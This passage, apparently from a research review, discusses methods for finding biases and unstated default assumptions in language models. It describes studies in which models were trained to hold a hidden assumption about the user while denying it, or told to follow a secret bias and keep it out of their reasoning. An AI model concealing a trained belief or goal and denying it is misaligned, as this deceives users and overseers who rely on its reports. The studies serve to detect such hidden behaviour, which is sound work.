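Once a reader has noticed that the roots are missing, anybody can count the pictures without them. The method needs no list of axes, but what readers notice depends on what they expect to find. Haghighi expected roots. A forester might have noticed that the tree had no disease, and a child that it had no birds. The researchers who noticed that the definitions of a human left out relationships knew a literature in which that contrast is central. Having at least two readers guards against careless interpretations, but two people who work on the same paper have probably read many of the same books.

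Single answers also give no rates. Suppose that each chatbot would define humans by their relationships in a share q of its answers. The chance that four single answers all leave this out is

$$(1 - q)^4$$

If chatbots gave the relational definition in three answers out of ten (q = 0.3), the chance of this result would still be 24%. The chance falls below 5% only when q exceeds 0.53. The exercise shows that chatbots sometimes omit the definition, but it can't establish whether they always do so or only moderately often.

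The chatbots in the exercise are also several generations old, so their answers are out of date. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a related survey of 42 multiple-choice questions about human nature, knowledge and the world, asking each question ten times. Two runs of the same model chose different options on 13% of the questions on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A single answer from a current model is therefore a decent guide to its usual choice from a list, though free-text answers may vary more.

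All eight models described people as interdependent when the survey offered that option. They may still leave the idea out when asked "What is a human?", which lists no options. Bard's follow-up answer suggests that a model can select an idea it would never volunteer. Interdependence is also a weaker claim than the one that interests Haghighi and colleagues, because separate individuals can depend on one another. Only two of the eight models endorsed collectivism, which puts the group before its members.

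A second questionnaire asked whether the world is alive and has intentions or is mechanical and indifferent. The models scored furthest below the human average on this one. The human sample consisted mostly of English speakers in the US, so the models described a more mechanical world than the people whose assumptions one would most expect them to copy. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B answered within the human range before post-training and below it afterwards. At least in that model, the missing perspective seems to have been available after the first phase of training and become less likely later. One pair of models isn't enough to establish whether this is general, or which part of post-training is responsible.

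The survey also provides a rough check on the contrast between the two tree prompts. Telling a model "You are a philosopher" didn't change how alive it rated the world, while a 171-word text about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care raised the rating. This resembles the tree pictures, which included roots when the prompt made a statement about the world but not when it gave a nationality. But on the longer survey, the plain job title "You are a tax accountant" moved the answers towards a human-centred view of nature, although it mentions neither nature nor what exists. A fact about a person can evidently change more than the style of an answer, and the two kinds of prompt differ less sharply than three pictures suggest.

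A closer follow-up to the exercise would ask a current model the bare question "What is a human?" 100 times and have readers from several traditions say what each answer leaves out, before being told what to look for. If the readers named different omissions, the researcher could count each one across all 100 answers. The counts would show how often the model omits relationships and how much of the original finding depended on who was reading.

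## Language models that propose what to test

A panel of readers needs time and money to list what an answer leaves out, and has to start again for every new kind of text. A language model can draft such a list in a minute. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had one model propose factors that might influence another model's decisions, then tested each proposal with an automated experiment.

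The study looks for *unverbalized biases* in yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. These are factors that systematically shift a model's decision, fairly or unfairly, but that the model doesn't mention in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Because the decisions are yes-or-no, the study doesn't search for default assumptions. But unverbalized biases and unmarked defaults both go unmentioned, so a method that finds the biases without a ready-made list of candidates might also help find the defaults.

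### From thirty applications to a list of biases

The loan task starts from 2,500 computer-generated applications, each a short text with the applicant's name, job, income, credit score and reason for borrowing. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A program converts each application into numbers that represent its meaning, sorts the applications into ten clusters and picks three from each, which gives 30 varied examples.
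2. OpenAI's o3 reads the 30 examples and proposes concepts that a biased person might react to, such as gender or tone. For each concept it writes one edit that makes the concept more prominent and one that does the opposite. It never sees the decisions of the model under test.
3. GPT-4.1-mini follows these edits to write two versions of each application. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per concept, and a concept survives only if at least 75% of its pairs differ in little else.
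4. The model under test judges the original applications. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the concept drops out.
5. The model judges both versions of 200 applications, then of more and more. A concept drops out if the model cites it in over 30% of the cases where the decision changed, or if a significant result has become very unlikely.
6. The concepts that remain and pass a significance test go into the report.

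The rating in step 3 removed 235 of 556 concepts across the study's three tasks. One of the removed concepts was résumé length. GPT-4.1-mini couldn't lengthen a résumé without adding achievements, so preferring the longer version might have been sensible.

Some impure pairs still get through. In a published example, Gemma 3 27B rejects an applicant who writes casually that he wants $73,937 for "a nice vacation", and approves him when he writes formally. In its reasoning, the holiday is a serious warning sign in the casual version but excusable in the formal one. But the formal version also says the trip is for "my family and me", while the casual one mentions nobody else. If GPT-4.1-mini added the family, it made a default assumption of its own.

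### Counting the flipped decisions

Suppose the model judges 1,000 applications in both a formal and a casual version. These counts are invented:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 610 | 70 |
| Formal version rejected | 30 | 290 |

In 900 pairs the verdict was the same both times. McNemar's test ignores these and looks only at the 100 that flipped. Some flips happen for no reason, because a model picks its words partly at random. If tone had no effect, though, about as many would go one way as the other. With b flips in favour of the formal version and c in favour of the casual one, the test statistic is

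$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(70 - 30)^2}{100} = 16$$

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 6 times in 100,000. The *effect size* is the difference between the two approval rates, which is 4 percentage points here (68% versus 64%).

A single test usually counts as significant if chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). If a researcher tests 90 concepts this way and none of them matters, she should still expect four or five false positives. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. For 90 concepts, the threshold is about 0.00056. The p-value of the result above is well below that. If the flips had split 60 to 40, p would be 0.046, which is low enough for a single test but far too high when testing 90 concepts.

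Checking the results after every stage also makes false positives more likely, so the procedure requires much stronger evidence at the start. After 200 of the 1,336 résumés have been judged, the square root of the test statistic must reach about 9, compared with 3.5 once all the results are in. Stopping early saved roughly a third of the cost, which came to about $5,000 in total, or $97 per reported bias.

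### What the models reacted to

Besides loans, the tasks were hiring (1,336 résumés for a software job) and university admissions (1,500 generated applications). Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table gives the smallest and largest effects from their results.

| Task | Version the models favoured | Models affected | Effect (points) |
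|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name, pronoun or label | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or other sign of a Black applicant | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity or religion | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
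| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Earlier researchers had chosen to test for gender and race effects in the same résumés and found them, so finding them again is a useful check. All of these effects favour women or minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they haven't tested this.

The effects of Spanish, fluent English and formal tone were new. The Spanish effect appeared in QwQ-32B, for a job that didn't require the language. In a follow-up on four other models, adding Spanish to a résumé raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German had almost no effect. This suggests that the models react partly to the ethnicity they associate with Spanish, rather than to languages in general. But the follow-up used only 200 résumés, and none of its results remained statistically significant after correction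 for multiple tests.

The study counts 52 biases, but this total includes the same bias in different models and several wordings of one bias in a single model. For example, it includes four versions of the gender effect in hiring for Claude Sonnet 4. The procedure doesn't need a list of axes to test, but only six results in the published tables concern something other than gender, ethnicity or religion. This is partly because the researchers' prompt told o3 to pay special attention to factors that shouldn't matter, and gave "protected attributes" as an example.

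About a third of the 52 results have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict their tiny p-values. The interval method treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing that McNemar's test uses, so the intervals are too wide. The list of results also varies between runs, which is a better reason for caution. In five runs of the loan task on the smaller Gemma model, the gender effect appeared every time, formal tone four times and minority ethnicity only twice.

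The list excludes some of the largest effects because the models' responses included them as reasons. In hiring, fluent English raised acceptance by 21.5 points on one model, and 79% of that model's responses cited it.

### From verdicts to open-ended text

A request for a week of dinners has no yes-or-no answer. For open-ended tasks like this, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a researcher could replace the verdict with another measurement, such as a quality score or a count of certain mentions. That seems manageable, but adapting the proposer is harder. o3 can pick out a name, a tone and a list of languages from a résumé, whereas the dinner request doesn't mention an oven, so a proposer that reads only the prompts has to come up with that factor without any cue in the text.

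The pairs can show that a model treats Keisha and Emily differently, but not which kind of applicant it defaults to when the application has no name. To find that out, the researcher has to compare both versions with the same prompt without a name.

A side experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues comes close to this. They had GPT-3.5-turbo respond to the propositions of the Political Compass, the questionnaire that Röttger and colleagues examined, while secretly playing a Democrat or a Republican. Compared with its ordinary answers, the model's rate of agreement rose by 23.4 points in the Republican role and 14.5 in the Democratic role. They take the smaller shift as a sign that the model already leaned Democratic. The evidence is weak, because agreeing with more propositions isn't a move to the left or the right, and the difference between the two roles wasn't significant. The experiment was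 meant to extend an earlier study by Motoki and colleagues, which compared the answers themselves. In that study, ChatGPT's ordinary answers correlated at 0.96 with its answers as a Democrat and at −0.12 with its answers as a Republican.

In the same way, a researcher can compare plans for the bare dinner request with plans for longer versions, as in the test for ample food money, and let a model propose the additions. The following is a sketch, not a published method:

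1. Show the proposer a sample of underspecified prompts together with some answers. Ask what a person would have to own, know or be able to do for each answer to work.
2. Turn each proposal into a pair of additions, such as "we have an oven" and "we have no oven".
3. Generate many answers to the bare prompt and to both longer ones.
4. Have a reader who can't see the prompts decide whether a household without an oven could follow each plan.
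5. Compare the three shares.

Say that 90 of 100 plans need an oven when the prompt is bare, 91 when the family has one, and 6 when it doesn't. The addition "we have an oven" told the model almost nothing new, so an oven is the default. The opposite addition is needed as well, because a detail can also leave the answers unchanged by being irrelevant:

| "We have X" changes the answers | "We have no X" changes the answers | Likely meaning |
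|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model assumes X |
| Yes | No | The model assumes there is no X |
| No | No | X is irrelevant, or the model ignores it |
| Yes | Yes | No single default, or the model reacts to any mention of X |

Showing the proposer the answers departs from the original design, but it makes missing facts easier to spot. The researcher should then test each proposal on fresh answers, so that a chance pattern in the first sample isn't mistaken for a real one. Arcuschin and colleagues also separated the two stages, using 30 inputs to generate proposals and hundreds or thousands to test them.

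It is also harder to show that a result hasn't changed than to show that it has. With 100 plans per version, the one-point difference between 90 and 91 has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The researcher would have to decide beforehand how small a difference to count as no change. If she chose five points, she would need about 1,000 plans per version.

Mentioning the oven at all can also change the plans. People seldom mention an oven unless it matters, so a model that reads "we have an oven" may fill the plan with roasts. For this reason, step 4 compares plans by who could follow them rather than by how similar their texts are. "We have no oven" may suggest that the family is short of money, which may lead the model to plan cheaper meals.

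Finally, the rule against cited concepts would become a check on whether the answer states its assumption. An answer that says "You'll need an oven for four of these" does so, while one that only says "preheat the oven" assumes the user has an oven without saying so.

### Starting from named people

Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) work with open-ended text in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*. They fix the identities in advance and leave open what the model will associate with them. Their prompts ask for a story of at most ten sentences about, for instance, John at a school or "Lily, a Buddhist" at a stock exchange. The identities cover gender, race and religion, and the prompts use 87 places. For each prompt type, each model wrote more than 29,000 two-character stories.

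Another model, Qwen3-32B, lists each character's essential traits, checks its own list, and splits compound traits, so that "confident public speaker" becomes "confident" and "public speaker". A program merges traits with similar meanings. Then, within each type of place, such as health care, a score shows how strongly a trait Y belongs to an identity A:

$$S(Y, A) = \frac{n_A(Y) - \min_B n_B(Y)}{N_A}$$

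Here n_A(Y) is the number of A's trait lists that include Y, the minimum is the lowest such count among the other identities, and N_A is the total number of A's lists. Pan and colleagues keep a trait if its score is above zero and its frequency differs among the identities (chi-squared test, p < 0.05). They then use Qwen3-32B to remove traits that are true by definition, such as "female" for a woman.

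In the two-character stories by Llama 3.2 3B, this produced 277 associations for women, 167 for men and between 590 and 832 for each race or religion. Women were nervous in legal settings, men were supportive, and Buddhists meditated at work, at school and at sports venues. Pan and colleagues list "entrepreneur" for Black characters and "medical professional" for Asian characters among the less expected associations. Prompting for negative experiences nearly doubled the number of associations for both women and men.

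Many of these associations are slight, and some are probably noise. The average score for women was 0.0045, which is less than one extra story in 200. Each trait is tested separately at the usual 0.05 threshold, with no correction for the number of traits. If all the associations were due to chance, the p-values below 0.05 would average about 0.025. For men in the one-character stories they averaged 0.024, so a large part of that list could be chance. For the religions they averaged about 0.010, which suggests that far more of those associations are real.

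The score also has a low threshold, because a trait counts as distinctive of an identity if it is more common there than in the identity where it is least common. In health care, for example, "nervous" counts as distinctive of both white and Asian characters.

Comparing identities only with each other can miss default assumptions that the model makes about everyone. If every character in every hospital story arrived by car, the counts would be equal and the car would score zero. The car might not even be counted, since the instructions tell Qwen3-32B to leave out minor details. Adding a character with no stated identity would show which group she most resembles. But detecting an assumption that the model makes about everyone would require comparing these stories with something else, such as stories by people or a prompt about someone without a car.

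### When the proposer finds the same things normal

Earlier work on images also had a language model propose the axes. OpenBias (Moreno D'Incà and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read captions and propose attributes that might be skewed in the images, then checks the images for them. *Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of analysis showed that the image generator Stable Diffusion favours certain laptop brands. This is a default assumption because a caption about a person with a laptop leaves the brand open, and the generator has to draw a particular laptop.

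Rani and colleagues applied the idea to text. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to propose about nine categories of possible bias for each of 150,000 captions, with multiple-choice questions. One caption describes a woman under a pink umbrella in the city and is paired with a question about the weather. The right answer is "unknown", so a model that answers "rainy" has made a default assumption.

All these systems can find only what the proposer suggests, a limit that Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. This limit is especially serious for defaults, because a proposer or judge trained on much of the same text as the model being tested may share the assumption it is meant to find.

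There is some evidence that proposers miss things, but none that shared training text is the cause. *MineTheGap* (2025), a rival method for pictures, gave OpenBias the caption "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket." OpenBias's proposer suggested the kind of animal and the material of the basket, but the caption already states both, so OpenBias discarded them and found no bias. For a lioness in tall grass, the suggestions included the animal itself and the height of the grass. In these cases the proposer named what the text said, but finding defaults requires naming what it left out. In a test by *AutoDebias* (2025), OpenBias recognised chosen biases with 31.1% accuracy, against 91.6% for the new method. Competitors picked the test cases in both comparisons, and a failure may lie in the filters or the picture checks rather than in the proposer.

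Models may also test their own ideas badly. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had eleven language models work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether they fit. The models often proposed sequences that would confirm their guess. Instructions meant to counter this raised their success rate from 42% to 56%. A model investigating ovens might likewise try only "we have an oven", see no change and conclude that its guess was right. The sketch above guards against this by always testing the opposite as well.

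Arcuschin and colleagues checked their procedure against known answers. They instructed a Gemma model to follow a secret bias, such as favouring one gender, and to keep it out of its reasoning. The procedure caught 34 of 40 biases. In the six misses, the model that checks for cited reasons wrongly classified Gemma as having mentioned the bias. Because the biases came from the list that the procedure had already proposed, this check measured how well the tests work but not what the proposer overlooks.

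A cheap remedy is to add proposers from other companies, since all the helper models in the study came from OpenAI. o3's proposals for all three tasks cost $1.19, so proposals from five other companies' models would add little, though testing the extra concepts would add a significant cost. A longer list also requires a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, but this matters less. With 100 flipped decisions, going from 90 concepts to 180 raises the split needed for significance from 68–32 to 69–31.

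Examples can also steer a proposer away from obvious suggestions. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in LLM judges, starts from a library of known biases and has a teacher model look for others in the judge's mistakes. It keeps only those that are missing from the library and that further tests confirm. A library of defaults could start with the assumptions that people have ovens, bank accounts and payslips, although a proposer may then mostly suggest other defaults about kitchens and money.

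Different models may still share a default, in which case people have to propose testing for it. Arcuschin and colleagues' procedure accepts concepts from people as well as from models. People can also find defaults by reading the outputs. The categories in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) came from repeated reading of model responses. One category covers answers that assume people of some races live on public assistance and people of others have stable finances, although the user said nothing about money. The choice of readers matters, like the choice of models, because readers may share defaults too. Comparing two models' outputs directly avoids part of this problem, because it can reveal a default that differs between them even if nobody finds it strange.

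Two separate lists also permit a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a model proposes 40 real defaults, a group of readers proposes 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the model and the readers have found 50 defaults, so about ten remain. This estimate assumes the two lists are independent. If the model and the readers overlook the same defaults, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low, so it is more useful as a minimum. It would be more believable if the readers' lives had little in common with the text the model learned from.

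## A test with a planted assumption about the user

*Model diffing* is the automatic search for systematic differences between two models. It compares the models' answers without starting from a list of attributes, so it could find a default nobody would have thought to propose. To check what it misses, researchers can first train an assumption, called a *planted assumption*, into one of the models.

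Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They used a version of Gemma, an open model from Google, that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Neither of the two model diffing methods they tried detected the assumption.

### Sorting descriptions of the differences

Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and got one answer to each prompt from the original Gemma and one from the trained version. Both methods use this data to produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more than Model B".

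In the first method, a language model describes the differences:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar descriptions. With the names gone, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same group.
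3. Gemini summarises each group as one short hypothesis that others can test.
4. The program restores the names and counts them. If at least 65% of the descriptions in a group are about the same model, the hypothesis names that model. Otherwise the group drops out.

Gemini therefore has to notice a difference in individual pairs of answers, and has to notice it often enough to form a group.

### Turning a text into a list of features

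The second method relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. While a language model reads a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list is hard to interpret because it usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. For an activation x, it computes

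$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here z is the longer list, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild the original activation from z. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is the sum of the entries in z, multiplied by a constant λ, so every entry the network uses adds to the loss. Suppose the network can rebuild an activation from 3 entries that add up to 4, with an error of 0.5, or from 40 entries that add up to 20, with an error of 0.1. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 with 3 entries and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with 40, so training favours using 3.

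The entries of z are called *features*, and many of them match a single concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position*. Internet text covers an enormous number of concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few. A list with room for every concept and a penalty for each entry used should therefore assign roughly one entry to each concept. Their examples include a feature for economic inequality in news headlines and one for the Byzantine Empire that is active on sentences about it in English, French and Spanish.

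SAE features don't come with names, so *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses labels such as "mentions of dogs", which a language model writes after seeing ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads each text, and an SAE with 65,536 features processes the reader's activations. For each feature, the program takes the highest value across the text's tokens and records whether the feature was active at all, which gives 65,536 yes-or-no values per text. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so the method also works for models whose internal activity is private.

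The program compares two collections by subtracting each feature's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. If a feature for cup measurements is active in 620 of 1,000 recipes by one model and 90 of 1,000 by another, the difference is 53 percentage points, and the feature goes near the top of the list.

Jiang and colleagues first tried this on collections with known differences, such as descriptions of films in different genres. They had GPT-5 compare the top five features with the true difference, scoring 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related idea. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for answers written in different tones.

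They then compared the answers of Grok-4 with those of nine other recent models and found that Grok-4 cleared up ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often. They had not set up the comparison to look for differences in how models handle underspecified prompts. One prompt is a riddle about eggs in a carton that ends by asking how many have left the basket. Grok-4 points out that there was no basket earlier in the riddle, and answers for several possible readings. A similar comparison of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5 found that newer ones more often mention trade-offs and, since GPT-4.1, offer personalised follow-ups. Having language models do the whole comparison cost two to eight times as much.

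### Do features suit a search for unknowns?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful when researchers don't know in advance which concept they are looking for. They were responding to disappointing results on tasks that specify the concept. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. This is unsurprising, since rewriting an activation as features loses some information.

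Finding which of all possible concepts make people click on a headline is a different task, because the researcher has no concept to specify. An SAE gives her tens of thousands of candidates, and she can pick those that predict clicks. In a study that Peng and colleagues cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Movva led that study and shares first authorship of the position paper with Peng, so a test by other researchers would be more persuasive.

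Their best argument is that mistakes are easier to catch in a search than in detection. If a feature misses half the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will work poorly. But a researcher who only wants ideas can take the label "protests" and check the headlines for it without using the feature again.

Looking for default assumptions is also a search for unknown concepts, because an assumption like the oven is hard to find if nobody has thought of it. However, the 65,536 features are also a list, although no person chose them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that what an SAE can find depends on its training data, in this case conversations with chatbots. If the SAE has no feature for a household that shares its kitchen, the comparison can't detect that concept. Only 61,521 of the features had labels. They think this may be because Goodfire, which published the SAE, removed many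 harmful ones.

Both methods also rely on language models to judge what is important. After finding the features with the largest differences, Jiang and colleagues had a language model relabel 200 of them and then pick out the "most significant, interesting differences". Kempf and colleagues had language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, with instructions to penalise trivial or obvious ones. Such a model could easily rate a default that everybody shares as trivial.

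For the test on Gemma, Kempf and colleagues changed the feature method so that the reader sees the prompt as well as the answer. "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

### How the assumption got into Gemma

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Gemma 2 9B to assume a female user and another to assume a male one. They wanted each model to use this assumption but deny knowing the user's gender.

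The main training set consists of 500 first-person questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender. The planted assumption includes both biology and stereotypes. One user asks how much iron "someone with my characteristics" needs each day. The female version's answer is 18 mg for most women aged 19 to 50, with a mention of blood loss from menstruation, and the male version's is 8 mg. Another user asks how long they spend choosing clothes for an important event. The female version's answer is "a noticeable amount of time", and the male version's is just a few minutes.

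The questions never state the user's gender, so the model has to infer it from the pattern of answers. Another 150 examples train it to refuse when a user asks what gender it thinks she is. Early versions of the model confused the user's gender with their own, so 75 more examples train it to reply that an AI has no gender. Cywiński and colleagues also added ten times as much unrelated conversation. Without it, the planted assumption could have left a trace in everything the model processed, making the assumption unrealistically easy to find.

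Next, they asked each version 400 questions with two possible answers, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The trained versions did about as well as ordinary Gemma when the prompt stated the user's gender, so the training had taught them the assumption.

### Side effects instead of the assumption

Kempf and colleagues scored every hypothesis on 500 prompts that neither method had used. For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one of the answers. Its *accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which the judge picked the model that the hypothesis named:

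$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks an answer}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{picks that match the hypothesis}}{\text{all picks}}$$

One hypothesis about Gemma is that the trained version repeats itself more. The published frequency of 13.6% corresponds to a pick in 68 of the 500 pairs, and the published accuracy of 94.1% corresponds to 64 of those 68 picks being for the trained version. If the two models repeated themselves equally, the accuracy would be about 50%.

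Earlier work combined these two numbers into one by subtracting the share of wrong picks from the share of right ones. For repetition, that gives (64 − 4)/500 = 0.12. Kempf and colleagues keep them separate because very different hypotheses can get the same combined score. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

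The table shows some of the hypotheses about Gemma. It also includes a version of another open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The "descriptions" method groups descriptions written by a language model, and the "features" method uses an SAE.

| Trained model | Method | What the trained model does more | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, female user | Descriptions | Gives much shorter answers | 83.0% | 97.3% |
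| | Descriptions | Repeats itself | 13.6% | 94.1% |
| | Descriptions | States made-up facts with confidence | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| | Features | Gives short, direct answers and then stops | 32.7% | 96.3% |
| | Features | Writes repetitive or nonsensical text | 7.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen, risky finance | Descriptions | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| | Descriptions | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
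| | Features | Gives harmful advice as a simple or certain solution | 17.2% | 96.5% |

Both methods found the bad advice in Qwen but missed Gemma's assumption that the user is female. The differences they did find in Gemma are real, but are side effects of the training. Models tend to copy the style of the answers they are trained on, which is probably why both trained models' answers became so short. Qwen's average answer fell from 496 tokens to 68.

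A researcher who didn't know about the planted assumption would have had no reason to suspect a failure. She would have received a list of accurate hypotheses, and high accuracy doesn't show whether anything is missing from the list. Kempf and colleagues include this among the limits of their scores.

The two methods were about equally accurate, so this test doesn't show the advantage in finding unknowns that Peng and colleagues expect from SAEs. The features also gave more literal results. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini, the description method found that the newer one organises information in tables, while the feature method found that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Descriptions of punctuation are a poor way to find a model's assumptions about its users, because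 someone would still have to recognise the assumption behind the punctuation.

### Prompts that never call on the assumption

The methods might have failed on Gemma because they missed the assumption in the answers, or because the answers never showed it. Kempf and colleagues first checked whether the model still behaved as intended. It did on questions like those Cywiński and colleagues had used, such as "What should I wear to a wedding?"

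They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. For each of these, they collected 200 answers from each version of Gemma and had two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, decide which answers assumed a female user.

Both judges found such an assumption in fewer than 7% of answers from either model. They found it slightly more often in ordinary Gemma than in the version trained to make it, though the difference was not statistically significant. For English prompts alone, the judges disagreed about which model made the assumption more often. Kempf and colleagues repeated the test on 513 top-rated prompts selected from 19,855 and again found no significant difference.

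At a rate below 7%, the 57 suitable prompts would produce at most about four answers that assume a woman in the original 1,000, and ordinary Gemma would produce about as many. Four descriptions can hardly form a group, and about half of them would name the wrong model. In general, if a comparison uses n prompts, a share s of them calls on the assumption, and the models' rates on those prompts differ by d, the expected surplus of answers with the assumption is

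$$n \times s \times d$$

If the trained model had assumed a woman 50 percentage points more often on the 57 prompts, it would have given about 28 more such answers (1,000 × 0.057 × 0.5). That is close to the 34 for Qwen (3.4% of 1,000), so the methods would have had a fair chance of finding the surplus. With d near zero, a larger sample of the same kind of prompt doesn't help.

In one prompt, a user asks for a travel guide article on staying safe in Morocco. The trained model addresses a female reader in only 30% of its answers, as in "As a woman, be especially mindful of how you dress". In the others, it gives general advice about valuables and dark streets. The prompt also isn't a very good test, because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the model on people's questions about themselves, and the reader of a travel guide is not the user who requested the article. If many of the suitable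 prompts were like this, they tested the planted assumption only indirectly.

The judges' readings were also unreliable. Two answers about what to pack for Morocco advise modest dress, "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled only one of them as assuming a female user. The same model writes the descriptions in the first method and summarises the features in the second, so both methods might have missed the assumption even if it had appeared more often.

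The risky advice was easier to find for several reasons. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make its behaviour worse on other subjects, so more of the 1,000 prompts could reveal the effects of Qwen's training. The original Qwen hardly ever gives dangerous advice, whereas ordinary Gemma already addresses some readers as women. And a judge can recognise dangerous advice in a single answer, while "especially for women" may or may not mean that the model assumes the user is a woman.

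Kempf and colleagues suggest that prompts on topics where gender matters might have exposed the assumption. But a researcher can collect such prompts only if she already suspects gender, in which case she is running a closed-list audit. To find assumptions she doesn't already suspect, she could use a filter that names no attribute, such as one that selects all kinds of underspecified prompts, much as Malaviya and colleagues did. These prompts wouldn't all involve gender, but they would probably reveal more assumptions of every kind than a random sample that includes requests for code or translation.

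Rare assumptions might also be easier to find if the program didn't pool all the prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing two models one context at a time. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one context and writes a hypothesis about how they differ, and a second model tests it on pairs the first hasn't seen. A difference limited to questions about clothes would then compete only with other differences in answers about clothes, but someone would still have to include a context in which the assumption matters.

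### Reading the model instead of its answers

An assumption may also be detectable inside a model even when the model's answers don't show it. Cywiński and colleagues tested this with everyday questions that seldom depend on gender, such as "How can I improve my posture while I work at a desk?" For each question and answer, a small auditor model, Gemma 3 4B, had to guess whether the trained model assumed the user was a man or a woman.

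Some of the time, the auditor also received information from inside the model. Cywiński and colleagues applied an SAE to the activations at words such as "I" and "my", where they expected the model to represent the user. They ranked the features by how strongly they were active, and gave less weight to features that are active in most texts:

$$\text{score} = \text{average activation} \times \log\frac{1}{\text{share of tokens on which the feature is active}}$$

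If two features have the same average activation, one that is active on one token in 1,000 scores ten times as high as one active on half of all tokens (6.9 against 0.69). The auditor looked through the descriptions of the top 200 features and based its guesses on those that clearly concerned gender. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the female and male versions of the model. The control uses the same information from ordinary Gemma.

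| What the auditor saw besides the question and answer | Trained model | Ordinary Gemma (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8 | – |
| The next words the model would predict from a middle layer | 68.2 | 51.5 |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 85.4 | 50.0 |

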